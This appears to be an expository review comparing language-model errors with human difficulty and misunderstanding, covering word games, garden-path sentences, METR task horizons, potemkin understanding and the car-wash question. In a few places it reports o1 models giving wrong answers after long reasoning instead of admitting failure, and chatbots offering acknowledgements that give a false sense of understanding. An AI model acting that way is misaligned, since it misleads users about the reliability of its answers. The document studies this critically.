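The researchers combined the two sources of error to look for a safe operating region, a range of difficulty in which the model almost never errs or people reliably catch its errors. They found one only for easy additions and for a wider range of anagrams. Both are easy to check. Someone who can't unscramble a 12-letter word can still compare the letters of a proposed answer with those in the question. But a person who doesn't know the largest city near a small town has no quick way to check an answer. So the safe region seems to depend on how hard an answer is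 to check as well as on how hard it is to produce.

Participants could tell which questions were hard, but they did not reject more answers as the questions got harder. They accepted many wrong answers to questions they probably would not have expected a person to get right. Zhou and colleagues take this as a sign that people rely too much on the models.

### How far the findings reach

Some of the "easy" questions were not easy for people. The researchers divided each test into 30 groups of equal size, so even the easiest group in a test can contain hard questions. The Toronto question is the easiest of the three locality examples printed in the paper, yet participants expected an average person to fail such a question 92% of the time, so a model that gets it wrong has not failed at something people find easy. The evidence is stronger for addition and anagrams, where the easiest items are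 simple. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that their participants were mostly non-experts and that this raised the difficulty scores on some tests.

The researchers also had no data on how often people use each wording, and they left out models that use tools or reason at length. Leaving out those models matters more now than it did in 2024, since a current chatbot can add two 100-digit numbers by running a short program. The study doesn't separate misreadings from other mistakes, even though a model that gives the wrong sum may have understood the question.

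After publication, the team collected examples from four newer models: o1-preview, o1-mini, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B. The o1-preview model unscrambled "tnelcccerneiumleoes" into "electroluminescence" but turned "myyum", which has only two m's, into "mummy" instead of "yummy". On some of the hardest questions, the two o1 models spent between 50 and more than 140 seconds reasoning and then gave a wrong answer rather than responding that they could not solve the problem. Zhou and colleagues call these examples anecdotal. Because the team chose them to show the problem, they prove that such failures still happened but can't be used to estimate how often.

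### Words that players find and models miss

Tuck and Verma (2025), in *Orthographic Constraint Satisfaction and Human Difficulty Alignment in Large Language Models*, had a better measure of what people find easy. They used the New York Times Spelling Bee, a daily game in which players make as many words as they can from seven letters, one of which must appear in every word. For each of 58 puzzles, they had the results of 10,000 players, so they knew how often people found each word and did not have to estimate it.

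They tested 39 configurations (combinations of a model and its settings) from three families: Qwen3, Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5-mini. The rank correlation between how hard a word was for players and how often a model missed it ranged from 0.28 to 0.42 across models. Even the highest correlation accounts for only about 18% of the variation in the ranking. Human difficulty therefore predicted model errors much less well than in the 2024 study, although the 2024 correlations were calculated from averages over groups of questions, and such correlations tend to be higher than those for single items.

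The models almost always missed some words that most players found. On average, 91% of players found "data", but the models missed it 94% of the time. The results for "toon", "papa" and "annotation" were similar. The models missed "loll" even more often, 98% of the time, although 83% of players found it.

However, these figures make the strongest models look worse than they were, because 30 of the 39 configurations were versions of Qwen3. The best of those found only 23% of all the valid words, compared with 68% for the best GPT-5-mini configuration. Only three configurations were GPT-5-mini. If all three had found a word and every other configuration had missed it, the miss rate would still have been 92%, which is what Tuck and Verma report for "toon". But GPT-5-mini missed "loll" in at least seven of its nine attempts. The word appeared in three puzzles, which makes 117 attempts across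 all configurations, and a miss rate of 98.3% means that only two of them succeeded.

The players also had an advantage because they could use the game's hints, which include the number of remaining words by first letter and length. Tuck and Verma chose their list of strange misses by looking for words that people found easy and models missed, so the list shows the extreme cases.

Tuck and Verma suggest that the models favour common sequences of letters and so overlook words with repeated or doubled letters, even when the word itself is common. This resembles what McCoy and his co-authors found with ciphers, but the Spelling Bee study did not test this explanation. The models were much better at following the rules than at finding words, and none of them used a forbidden letter in its final list. A user reading such a list would see mostly valid words and no sign that "data" was missing.

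The models' average correlation with one another on which puzzles were hard was 0.457, higher than any model's correlation with the players. This suggests that the models agree with one another more than with people, but the two figures are not directly comparable. The correlation between models is calculated over whole puzzles and the correlation with players over single words, and averaging over a puzzle removes a lot of noise. Both are also less strict than error consistency, which measures how much more often two respondents fail on the same items than their accuracies alone would produce.

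### Puzzles that people fail and a model solves

Newer models do better on easy items, judging by *The Shared Word* (van Noord and Voors, 2026), which tested people and models on the same Dutch word puzzles. Each puzzle has three clues to different meanings of one word. One puzzle describes a football coach, a drink similar to eggnog and a lawyer, and the answer is *advocaat*. Three native speakers attempted each of the 200 test puzzles, and 54% of their attempts were correct. The table groups the puzzles by how many of the three people solved them and shows what percentage four of the model versions each got right.

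| Model | No person (43 puzzles) | One (47) | Two (53) | All three (57) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 21.3 | 33.3 | 41.5 | 55.8 |
| GPT-4o | 31.8 | 45.4 | 62.6 | 78.1 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, no reasoning | 46.5 | 63.5 | 75.8 | 87.4 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, maximum reasoning | 72.5 | 90.4 | 93.4 | 95.3 |

All four did better on the puzzles that more people had solved. But GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model from July 2026, also solved 72.5% of the puzzles that all three people had missed. Van Noord and Voors looked through those puzzles and could not find a single reason for its success. Someone who used human difficulty to decide what to ask it would rule out many questions that it could answer.

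Human difficulty still helps to predict the remaining errors. Sol failed 27.5% of the puzzles that nobody had solved and 4.7% of those that everyone had. GPT-4o, a 2024 model, failed about 22% of that easiest group. Sol came much closer to a safe region than the models in the 2024 study did on most tests. But the test is small, and 4.7% of the 57 easiest puzzles is fewer than three. Three human attempts per puzzle also give only a rough idea of how hard the puzzle is for people in general.

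People and models differed more in what they did when they were stuck. Of one participant's 79 answers initially marked wrong, 47 were blank. Sol with maximum reasoning had 28 answers initially marked wrong, and only seven were empty. Van Noord and Voors found that the models left answers empty mostly because they had repeated the same candidate answers until they ran out of tokens. Most of Sol's other wrong answers fitted one or two of the three clues, so a reader who checked only the first clue could easily have accepted them.

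### Sentences that both people and models misread

Amouyal, Meltzer-Asscher and Berant (2025) came closer to testing whether a model has understood what somebody wrote, which neither word game does. In *Comparing Human and Language Models Sentence Processing Difficulties on Complex Structures*, they gave people and 31 models seven kinds of sentence that psychologists know to be confusing, and followed each sentence with a question about its meaning.

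Four of the seven were garden-path sentences, which lead readers into a wrong interpretation that they then have to abandon. In "While the man hunted the deer ran into the woods", most people first take the deer to be what the man hunted. The expected answer to whether the man had hunted the deer was no, but people gave the expected answer to only 13% of questions about sentences of this type. Guessing between the two possible answers would have given about 50%, so the sentence had misled them.

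GPT-5, set to reason only briefly, had trouble with the same sentences. It answered 46.8% of the garden-path questions correctly, but 93.7% of the questions about the other three structures. People answered only 25.8% and 32.4% correctly. One of the other structures nests clauses inside each other, as in "The man that the teacher that the student liked called sat". People got 32% of those right and GPT-5 got 98%. Amouyal and colleagues suggest, but have not tested, that such sentences overload a person's working memory but not a model's, whereas a garden-path sentence requires the reader to discard a wrong interpretation.

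High reasoning effort raised GPT-5's score by 29 to 55 percentage points on each type of garden-path sentence. So a user who doesn't know how long the model reasoned can't be sure whether it will misread the same request in the same way again.

The human scores understate how well people read. The sentences appeared one word at a time, so people could not look back, and an answer that took longer than five seconds counted as wrong. Some of the expected answers are also debatable. For "The deer ran into the woods while the man hunted", which has no misleading structure, people still gave the expected answer only 19% of the time. A reader could reasonably suppose that the man was hunting the deer, though this isn't stated.

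In this study, models made some of their mistakes in the same places people do. This does not necessarily help users, because a person who has misread a sentence the same way as the model will think the model's answer is right.

### Task length as a measure of difficulty

The strongest evidence that model errors follow human difficulty comes from software. METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, measures a task's difficulty by how long a skilled person needs to complete it. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) collected about 170 tasks, ranging from picking out a file by its name in three seconds to projects of many hours. Professionals made more than 800 timed attempts, totalling 2,529 hours. The logarithm of the human time accounted for about 80% of the variation in the models' average success on each task.

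To summarise a model's ability, Kwa and colleagues fit a curve:

P(success) = σ(β(log *h* − log *t*))

Here *t* is the time a person needs, *h* is the model's 50% time horizon (the length of task at which it succeeds half the time), and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The function σ turns any number into a probability, and it turns 0 into one half.

This curve can also be used to estimate how often models fail on easy tasks. Kwa and colleagues found that the task length at which models succeed 80% of the time is four to six times shorter than the 50% horizon. If we take the factor to be five, each fivefold cut in length multiplies the odds of success by four. They put the 50% horizon of o3, an OpenAI reasoning model from 2025, at about 110 minutes. By this calculation, o3 would succeed on 80% of tasks that take a person 22 minutes, 94% of those that take about four and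 a half minutes, and 98.5% of those that take just under a minute. METR's result is thus another case of the gradual pattern, in which success falls very regularly as tasks get harder but the chance of failure never reaches zero, even on easy tasks.

Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed METR's enlarged set of 228 tasks and 26 AI systems without assuming a straight-line relationship between human time and difficulty. Human time was still a good guide to difficulty across the whole set. But the fitted curve was almost flat between 2 and 30 minutes, so a task that takes a professional half an hour was on average hardly more difficult for the systems than one that takes two minutes.

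Nguyen and Fithian also looked at repeated attempts by the same system at the same task. If each attempt were an independent draw with a probability set by the task's length, about 60% of these groups of attempts would be all successes or all failures. The actual figure was 83%, so a system tends to be consistently able or consistently unable to do a particular task, for reasons that task length does not capture. The original study also found that tasks of the same length varied widely in difficulty for models, and that models did worse on the "messier" ones, such as those that are novel or set in a changing environment.

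### Why length and perceived difficulty give different answers

Part of the difference comes from the range of tasks. METR's take people from about a second to 30 hours, a factor of more than 100,000, and almost any sensible measure of difficulty will separate a three-second question from a day's work. Nguyen and Fithian learned very little from human time within the range of 2 to 30 minutes, a factor of 15. Many chatbot requests probably vary less in length than METR's tasks do, so a user has less to gain from judging how long they would take a person.

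Long tasks also fail more often because they contain more steps. If a model has a 1% chance of ruining the task at each step, it will complete about 90% of ten-step tasks but only about 37% of hundred-step tasks. This would happen even if every step were easy for a person and the model's weak points were unrelated to human ones. Length can therefore predict success well across long tasks even if it doesn't predict which short question the model will get wrong.

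For people too, how long a task takes is not the same as how difficult it is. METR calculates human time mainly from successful attempts, whereas the scores in the 2024 study reflect how often people expect an attempt to fail. Someone may solve an anagram in a few seconds or never solve it. Epoch AI's *where is my ten minute agi* cites OSWorld, a set of simple computer tasks that take people a median of about 112 seconds. People complete only about 73% of them, and the best systems of the time completed a little over 40%.

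The comparison between models and people also depends on which people are timed. When Kwa and colleagues tested real jobs from METR's own code, outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the staff who maintained it. The models' results fitted the contractors' times. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* therefore compares a time horizon to the work of somebody with little background knowledge, such as a new hire. A maintainer who judged a job by how long it would take her would expect too much of the model.

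METR's tasks are mostly in software, and a program can score all of them. *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents? (2025)* notes that reinforcement learning works best on such tasks. It also points out that some tasks, such as simple spatial reasoning, are quick for people and hard for AI systems, while others are quick for AI systems but would take people an extremely long time. According to Nguyen and Fithian, earlier researchers found that human time predicted success poorly for questions about videos and for a broad range of economically relevant tasks. The close fit between human time and model success in software may therefore not hold for a chatbot's other work.

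### Rating what a question demands

Another approach tries to predict a model's performance from several measures of difficulty instead of one. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power (2025)* does this with a collection of rated questions called ADeLe, short for annotated demand levels. As *Capabilities Ain't All You Need (2026)* explains, a language model rates each question on several scales, according to the knowledge and the kinds of thinking that a fully competent solver would need. Researchers then run the model they want to study on the whole collection, relate its successes and failures to those ratings, and use the result to predict how it will do on a new question.

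Such a profile can separate demands that people experience as a single "difficulty". A question might need little knowledge but several careful steps, and a model could be strong on one of these demands and weak on the other. But a chatbot user doesn't see these ratings and has to rely on a general impression of how hard the question is. The ratings also describe what a competent solver needs, which may not be what makes a model fail. For example, they would also have to record how common each task is before anyone could use them to predict that GPT-4 would decode text shifted by 13 letters better than text shifted by 2.

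## Tests of the kind of error: do models misunderstand as people do?

Models generally do worse on what people find hard, but this doesn't show that they misunderstand things in the way people do. Two students who find the same exam hard can fail different questions, or fail the same question for different reasons, one because she forgot a formula and the other because he misread the question. How models misunderstand matters to users because someone who gets a wrong reply usually works out what went wrong by imagining why a person might have said it.

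### Failing the same questions

Robert Geirhos, Kristof Meding and Felix Wichmann, who study human and machine vision, introduced error consistency in *Beyond Accuracy* (2020). It measures how much more often two respondents agree, by both being right or both being wrong, than their accuracies alone would produce:

κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

If two respondents each answer 90% of 1,000 questions correctly and their errors are unrelated, they should both be right on about 810 questions and both wrong on about 10, for an expected agreement of 0.82. If they instead agree on 930 questions, κ is (0.93 − 0.82)/(1 − 0.82), or about 0.61. Each respondent then shares 65 of their 100 errors with the other, compared with about 10 expected by chance. A κ of 1 would mean that they fail exactly the same questions.

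A low κ between a strong model and ordinary people may reflect a difference in ability. If one respondent is 90% accurate and the other 60%, κ can't exceed about 0.29, even if the weaker one fails every question that the stronger one fails. κ also ignores which wrong answer each respondent gave.

In tests of image recognition, Geirhos and his co-authors found that neural networks with different designs were remarkably consistent with one another in their errors, but their consistency with people was little above chance. In a 2021 follow-up, the best networks matched or beat people's accuracy on most of the distorted images but still made different mistakes from people.

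Language models also tend to make the same errors as one another. Kim, Garg and colleagues compared more than 350 models in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025). On one set of benchmark questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Random picks from three wrong options would have matched 33% of the time. A user who checks one chatbot's answer with another therefore gets weaker confirmation than two independent people would provide. The closest available figures for language models and people are the correlations of 0.28 to 0.42 in the Spelling Bee study, which are not values of κ.

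### Explaining a concept without being able to use it

Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025) point out in *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* that an exam for people works even though it covers only a tiny fraction of the possible questions about a subject. This is because people misunderstand a concept in a small number of predictable ways, and a good exam contains questions that expose each of them.

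In their formal version, *X* is the set of all texts relevant to a concept, such as definitions and examples. An interpretation is a function *f* that marks each text as valid or invalid, and *f*\* is the correct one. *F*ₕ contains every interpretation that a person might hold. A keystone set is a minimal set of questions that a person can answer correctly only by understanding the concept, so any *f* in *F*ₕ that agrees with *f*\* on the whole keystone set must be *f*\*.

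Suppose that people could misunderstand what a haiku is in only three ways. Some think the lines have 5, 8 and 5 syllables, some think any three-line poem is a haiku, and some think any short poem about nature is one. Asking how many syllables each line has would expose all three mistakes. Anyone who answered 5, 7 and 5 would therefore have understood, so this question alone would be a keystone set.

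The interpretations that models might hold form another set, *F*ₗ, which may include some that no person would hold. A model might give the right syllable counts when asked for them, yet accept any three-line poem when asked to judge one. It would pass the test without having understood the concept. Mancoridis and colleagues call this potemkin understanding, after the Potemkin villages, which were only facades, and call each resulting failure a potemkin.

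They conclude that a human exam is valid for models if *F*ₗ and *F*ₕ are the same. This condition is sufficient but not necessary, since an exam might also catch some misunderstandings that no person has. But someone writing an exam for people has no reason to check for those.

To look for potemkins, the researchers tested seven models from 2024 and early 2025 on 32 concepts: 12 literary techniques, nine ideas from game theory and 11 psychological biases. The models first had to define each concept, with a correct definition serving as the keystone. They then had to say whether an example fitted the concept, generate an example under extra conditions, and edit an example so that it did or did not fit. They defined the concepts correctly 94.2% of the time but often failed to apply them. For instance, GPT-4o correctly explained the ABAB rhyme scheme and then wrote lines that did not rhyme,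 though it recognised this when asked.

On tasks where guessing would be right half the time, the researchers doubled the error rate, so a published score of 1 means guessing rather than getting every answer wrong. The table gives the average scores for those three tasks and for two later tests.

| Test | Published score | Actual error or disagreement rate |
|---|---|---|
| Classify an example | 0.55 | About 27% |
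| Generate an example | 0.40 | 40% |
| Edit an example | 0.40 | 40% |
| Incoherence | 0.22 | 11% |
| Automated lower bound | 0.62 | 31% |

*Let's look at another LLMs lack true understanding paper*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that the doubling inflates the numbers. But its corrected table also wrongly halves the generation and editing scores, which the researchers had not doubled.

Its more serious objection is that the study had no human control group. Students also memorise definitions that they can't apply, so a correct definition may not show understanding even in people. For example, many physics students who can state Newton's third law still think that a lorry hitting a car pushes harder on the car than the car pushes back. Mancoridis and colleagues partly answer this objection by simulating a stricter test, in which a model also had to classify some examples correctly to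 pass. Models that passed did only modestly better on further examples. The physics students all make much the same mistake, which a teacher can anticipate. The important question for the potemkin argument is whether models' failures are equally predictable, which can't be determined from the error rates alone.

Some of the tasks also required more than understanding the concept. One game theory task asked for a three-by-three payoff table with no repeated numbers and an exact number of Pareto-optimal outcomes, meaning outcomes where no player can do better without another doing worse. A student who understands Pareto optimality could easily fail to construct such a table. Gemini 2.0 and Qwen2-VL got every generation task in game theory wrong, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet got none wrong in psychology. But Claude misclassified about 31% of the psychology examples. These were Reddit posts that psychologists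 had labelled by majority vote, and the right label for some of them may be debatable.

The researchers themselves graded the models' definitions and the literary examples that the models wrote and edited. Many of the concepts need specialist knowledge, but doing their own grading gave the researchers some discretion. If they accepted a vague definition as correct, they would have counted an ordinary misunderstanding as a potemkin.

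The incoherence test avoids much of this. Nine models wrote examples and non-examples of each concept, then judged their own work in a separate query. GPT-4o contradicted itself in 32% of cases, and the reasoning models o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1 did so in about 2%. When a model contradicts itself, at least one of its two answers must be wrong, so no human grader is needed to find the error. The error could still be a slip rather than a misunderstanding, but a person who had just written a poem meant to rhyme would rarely say that it didn't.

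To estimate a lower bound automatically, Mancoridis and colleagues had a model answer a question from a standard benchmark, write related questions, answer those and then grade its own answers. In one example, Claude was told that one person's father's grandfather and another's mother's grandfather were brothers. It correctly called the two people third cousins, but then rejected its own answer. The researchers count this as a potemkin because the model got the concept wrong, even if only when grading. They call the rate a lower bound because the method misses any wrong answers that the model approves.

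That reasoning holds only if every disagreement involves a misunderstanding of the concept. The model had to reject an answer if any part of the reasoning was wrong, so an arithmetic slip would count too. It also had to catch subtle errors that it had planted on request. The two automated tests also rank the models differently. o3-mini was the most coherent of the nine, yet it disagreed with the expected grade 33% of the time. The tests evidently measure different things, and neither measures how often people would do the same.

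### Adding a misleading detail

A model can also fail on a familiar problem when someone adds or changes a detail. The red herrings in Akimitsu's economics exam had a median length of 37 words and did not change the correct answers, so a remembered answer would still have been right. Akimitsu kept the problems private, and they don't appear in any public source in their current form. The exam therefore mainly tested whether a model could tell which parts of a new problem mattered, not whether it would repeat an old solution.

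The worst-affected model lost 27.3 percentage points of accuracy, more than twice the average loss. Accuracy fell most on problems the model itself rated as easy. A user would expect the opposite from a competent person, who usually makes fewer mistakes on problems they call easy. Akimitsu did not give the exam to people, so nobody knows how much the same passages would have distracted economics students.

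### Whether to walk to the car wash

The repair-shop question in The Indian Express also contains a misleading detail, the distance of 50 metres. In February 2026 a version about a car wash spread across social media because chatbots kept advising people to walk. IBM's *The viral “car wash” LLM challenge doesn’t mean what you think* quotes one model's advice: "Drive only if you're already in the car and it's unsafe to walk."

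For *Car Wash Test on 53 leading AI models*, Felix Wunderlich of Opper, a company that sells access to language models, put the question to 53 models ten times each. Five models answered "drive" every time, and 33 never did. Most wrong answers justified walking as quicker or better for the environment. One response from Claude Opus 4.5 was to "walk to the car wash, then drive your car through the wash", although the car was at home.

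Later models were not always better. GPT-5 answered correctly seven times out of ten, but its successors GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 never did. Some correct answers also relied on the wrong reasons. Perplexity's Sonar gave one correct answer, and its reason was that walking burns calories and that producing the food to replace them causes more pollution than driving 50 metres.

People make this mistake too. When Opper had the same question put to 10,000 people online, with the same two choices, only 71.5% said "drive". The rest said "walk", though some of them may have tapped a button without reading.

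*The Model Says Walk* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) points out that answering "drive" is weak evidence that a model has thought about the car, because a model that always recommends driving would also get the question right. The paper therefore suggests asking a second question, such as whether to walk or drive to the car wash to buy a gift card. The car isn't needed for that, so a model that understands both questions should change its answer.

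They wrote 100 such pairs, in which changing at most a few words reverses the right choice. In one pair, a couch becomes a lamp, which someone can carry. Five raters checked every question, and ten models answered each version seven times. The table shows how often four of the models chose the action the hidden requirement calls for, such as driving.

| Respondent | Requirement applies | Requirement removed | Difference |
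|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 99% | 12% | 0.88 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100% | 18% | 0.82 |
| GPT-5.4 | 92% | 31% | 0.61 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 80% | 39% | 0.41 |
| Human raters | 96% | 10% | 0.87 |

A respondent that always recognised when the requirement applied would score 1 in the last column. Claude Opus 4.6 never missed a requirement, but often acted as if there were one when there wasn't. All ten models made this second mistake more often than the first. The raters' scores are inflated because Li and colleagues kept only questions on which at least four of the five raters agreed.

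The car wash problem persisted in the model versions available in July 2026. On questions where something has to be physically present, GPT-5.4 chose the right action only 47% of the time and Llama 4 Scout 28%. When asked whether to walk or drive across the street to have new tyres fitted to a car, the models correctly said "drive" 46% of the time on average.

Li and colleagues varied the distance to the car wash from 10 metres to 100 kilometres for seven open-weight models, whose probabilities researchers can read directly. A person who realises that the car must be there will say "drive" at every distance. Six of the models preferred walking at short distances and switched to driving somewhere between 200 metres and 3 kilometres. In all seven, the preference changed with distance much as it did for a trip to a coffee shop. The need for the car only added a roughly constant push towards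 driving, when it should have settled the question.

In *Would You Walk to the Car Wash?*, Wu, Xue and colleagues (2026) tested a wider range of impossible requests, such as carrying water in a slotted spoon or buying umbrellas today to prevent yesterday's rain. All of them included numbers that could prompt a model to calculate an answer. The best of 12 models, Claude Opus 4.7, identified the problem and declined to calculate in 54.8% of the 1,145 cases, while GPT-5.5 did so in 45.5%. These rates are weak evidence about everyday use, because the researchers kept questions that a strong model had already failed. Models did worse on questions that contained more numbers.

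Some replies mentioned the impossibility but carried out the task anyway. When the researchers took such cases from four models and asked about the underlying fact without the original task, more than 90% of the new replies were sound. The models generally had the relevant knowledge but had failed to apply it. The published rates call for some caution, though, because each reply should have only one label, but the rates for Claude Opus 4.7 imply a total of about 111%.

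Wu and colleagues also report that the weaker models fail on largely the same questions. They measure this by dividing the number of questions both models fail by the number at least one fails. DeepSeek-V4-Flash and MiniMax-M2.7 failed about 88% and 91% of the questions, so their overlap would be about 81% even if their errors were unrelated. Error consistency would correct for this chance overlap.

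### Errors that models share with people

People also overlook things they know. Many people answer "two" when asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the ark, although they know that it was Noah. Psychologists call this the Moses illusion. In a French study from around 1980, researchers told primary-school pupils that a ship was carrying 26 sheep and 10 goats and asked how old the captain was. Most pupils worked out an age from the two numbers. Someone who remembers making mistakes like these may find the car wash error less strange.

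Models and people can also make similar reasoning errors. Many people accept the argument that all flowers need water, roses need water, and therefore roses are flowers. The argument is invalid, since the same reasoning would show that cats are flowers, but it seems sound because its conclusion is true. In *Language Models, Like Humans, Show Content Effects on Reasoning Tasks* (2024), Lampinen, Dasgupta and colleagues found that models, like people, reasoned more accurately when the content of a problem supported the logical answer. The models also tended to be less confident on the problems that took people longer.

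The similarity was weaker on the Wason selection task. In its classic form, four cards show A, K, 4 and 7, and the rule is that a card with a vowel on one side has an even number on the other. To test the rule, people have to turn over the A and the 7, but most choose the A alone or the A and the 4. The larger models did much better than the human participants, and their mistakes followed a different pattern.

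Larger models sometimes make more human-like mistakes than smaller ones. *Behavioral Economics of AI* (Bini, Cong and colleagues, 2026) tested models with experiments designed to reveal human biases. On questions about preferences, such as choices between gambles, larger and more advanced models answered more like people. On questions about beliefs, such as judgements of probability, they often gave the rational answer where people tend to go wrong. A user who expects such a model to share human biases would therefore predict its answers better on questions about preferences than on questions about beliefs.

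*Where Language Models Fail Like Aphasic Patients* (Yang, Newman-Norlund and colleagues, 2026) compares a model's errors, word by word, with those of people with aphasia, a loss of language ability after brain damage, often from a stroke. The researchers used a test in which 88 patients named 175 pictures, and gave the same pictures to LLaVA 1.6, a model that accepts images. To make the model fail, they added random noise to parts of it, across about 37 million naming attempts.

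They predicted that the model would resemble the patients in confusing meanings, as in "dog" for "cat", but not in confusing sounds, as in "mat" for "cat", because the model works with tokens and has no stage that assembles the sounds of a word. For six of the eight types of response, the same pictures tended to produce that response in patients and in the model, with correlations between 0.32 and 0.50. For the other two, similar-sounding words and invented words unlike the target, the correlations were 0.11 and 0.08, too small to distinguish from chance.

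The overlap is partial, since even a correlation of 0.50 accounts for only a quarter of the variation in the ranking. The researchers had also deliberately damaged the model, and chatbots in normal use seldom call a cat a dog. The two types of error that did not match are among the easiest for a listener to notice. Someone who hears "the mat needs feeding" knows at once that a word is wrong and can probably guess the intended one.

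### Comparing like with like

Differences between models and people may also come from how researchers test them. In *Performance vs. Competence in Human–Machine Comparisons* (2020), the psychologist Chaz Firestone argues that a system can fail a test without lacking the ability being tested. A person who can't read the small print on an eye chart, for example, may still be able to read. Researchers readily accept such explanations when people fail, and Firestone thinks they should look for them when machines fail too.

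In *Can Language Models Handle Recursively Nested Grammatical Structures?* (2024), Andrew Lampinen re-examined earlier studies that had concluded that models handled sentences with nested clauses less reliably than people. The people in those studies had received instructions and a lot of training, while the models were given no examples. When Lampinen gave large models a short prompt with a few examples, they did better than the people. He also reanalysed the human data and found that people may have been no better than chance on the hardest sentences at first.

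Raphaël Millière and Charles Rathkopf describe two related mistakes in *Anthropocentric Bias in Language Model Evaluation*. One is to overlook circumstances that keep a model from showing an ability it has. This mistake might affect the evidence from the car wash pairs, because the models had to choose between two options, whereas Li and colleagues' raters had training and could answer "depends". The other is to deny that a model has an ability because it uses a different method from people. That doesn't affect this evidence, because Li and colleagues judged the models only by their answers.

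However, test conditions don't always favour people. Participants in the garden-path study could not look back at the sentences, and the 10,000 people who answered the car wash question had no more help than the models. The potemkin study is harder to judge because it has no human results.

The wording of a prompt can make a large difference. In *Prompt Architecture Determines Reasoning Quality*, Jo (2026) asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 the car wash question 20 times without further instructions and got no correct answers. When he told the model to set out the situation, task, action and result before answering, it was right 85% of the time, so it evidently could solve the problem. In the tests by Li and colleagues, however, general instructions of this kind hardly helped models tell when a requirement applied. Only one of the 12 combinations of prompt and model they had planned to compare showed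 a clear improvement, and it was small.

A prompt that works on its own may stop working among other instructions. *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning* (2026) reports that Claude Sonnet 4.6 answered correctly in all 100 further trials with the four-step instruction alone. With the same instruction inside two longer prompts like those companies use in their products, the model gave 0 and 6 correct answers out of 20. Only two of those six mentioned that the car had to be at the car wash. Chatbot users usually can't see a company's instructions, and few would think to add their own to a question that seems this easy.

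## Conversations between people and models: who checks understanding, and what goes unnoticed

Most of the tests described so far marked a model's answer to a single question. In a conversation, the model can also ask what the user means, and the user can object when a reply misses the point. Recorded conversations show how often each side does this. They show much less about misreadings that neither side noticed, because nobody in the recording mentions them.

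### Counting grounding acts

For *Grounding Gaps in Language Model Generations* (2023), Shaikh, Gligorić and colleagues used conversations in which one person comforted another, tried to persuade them to give to charity, or taught them English. Whenever the supporter, persuader or teacher was due to speak, the researchers gave a model the conversation so far and had it write the next message. They then counted the grounding acts in the human messages and in the model's.

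Overall, models were 77.5% less likely than people to produce a grounding act, such as a follow-up question, an acknowledgement or a request for clarification. GPT-3.5 produced 64.3% fewer follow-up questions and 83.4% fewer acknowledgements than people did, and it never asked for clarification in the emotional support and persuasion conversations.

GPT-3.5 also used grounding acts at different points in the conversation than people did. Its agreement with the human speakers on where to use one averaged 0.11 for follow-up questions, 0.11 for acknowledgements and 0.002 for clarifying questions, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Some disagreement is natural, since a good conversation can go several ways, but the researchers found significantly higher agreement between people on the emotional support conversations.

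These counts are dated, because the models are from 2023. The comparison was also demanding, since comforting and teaching people consist largely of asking them questions. The method could not reveal a misreading, because the researchers went back to the human conversation at every turn, so a model's failure to ask a question never affected later turns.

### Who does the checking in real chats

For a second study, *Navigating Rifts in Human-LLM Grounding* (2025), Shaikh, Mozannar and colleagues used logs of real chatbot conversations from WildChat, a public collection of ChatGPT conversations, and from Microsoft's Bing Chat. They compared these with MultiWOZ, a set of conversations in which one person plays an assistant who makes travel bookings for another.

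In the chatbot logs, users did most of the grounding, the work of establishing mutual understanding. Models asked for clarification about a third as often as people did, and asked follow-up questions about a sixteenth as often. Users also had to repair and rephrase more often than users talking to a human assistant in MultiWOZ, where the rates were only 3% for repairs and 4% for reformulations. Some of that gap may come from the tasks, because booking a hotel leaves less room for misunderstanding than most of what people ask a chatbot.

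The models did produce more acknowledgements than the situation called for, and the researchers warn that these give a false sense of understanding. The 2023 result looks like the opposite, but that study compared a different model with supporters and teachers, who constantly acknowledge what they hear. A phrase that opens every reply, such as "Great question, I see what you need", is no evidence of understanding, because it appears whether or not the model has understood (a likelihood ratio of 1).

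Once a user had dealt with a grounding failure, later turns were more likely to deal with one too. This may be because a misreading damages everything built on it, or because some requests are hard to interpret and cause trouble throughout. The study offers some support for the second explanation, because the researchers trained a program to forecast grounding acts from the user's first message, before the model had replied. Both explanations are probably true of some conversations, and it is hard to tell them apart from logs.

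A conversation can also look smooth in a log when a misreading has gone unnoticed. Suppose someone in Leeds asks a chatbot when the clocks go back, and it answers with the first Sunday in November. That is correct for the United States, but British clocks go back on the last Sunday in October. The user says thanks and leaves. A researcher who reads the log will find a question, a relevant answer and an acknowledgement, just as in a successful exchange. Conversely, a log can appear to show a repair when a user has rephrased a request because she changed her mind.

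People may also let a chatbot's misreadings pass even when they notice them. A 2016 experiment by Corti and Gillespie found that people were less likely to repair a misunderstanding when they believed they were talking to a machine rather than a person. Counting the complaints in a log therefore underestimates the number of misreadings by an unknown amount. Researchers can partly avoid this problem by giving people and models a joint task with a known right answer, which reveals a failure whether or not the participants notice it.

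### Working without a shared view

In *A Benchmark to Assess Common Ground in Human-AI Collaboration*, Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley (2026) had 40 people solve puzzles with GPT-4.1 by typed chat. One partner, the Helper, saw a pattern made of four tiles. The other, the Worker, had to rebuild it from the Helper's messages, choosing from 24 tiles, many of them similar. The person was the Helper in half the pairs and the Worker in the rest. After a practice round, each pair solved four puzzles that used the same four tiles in different arrangements.

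In half the pairs, the Helper received a picture of the Worker's board whenever the Worker reported a move. In the other half, the Helper had only the Worker's messages. Earlier experiments with pairs of people had found that they make up for losing sight of the board by describing the pieces in more detail, confirming more and asking more questions.

The pairs that included GPT-4.1 did not do this. Without the shared view, they used about as many words as the other pairs and solved significantly fewer puzzles. When the person was the Helper, both sides clarified and repaired significantly less than they did with the shared view. Most of their messages simply accepted what the other had said. Accuracy did not improve from the first puzzle to the last, with or without the shared view.

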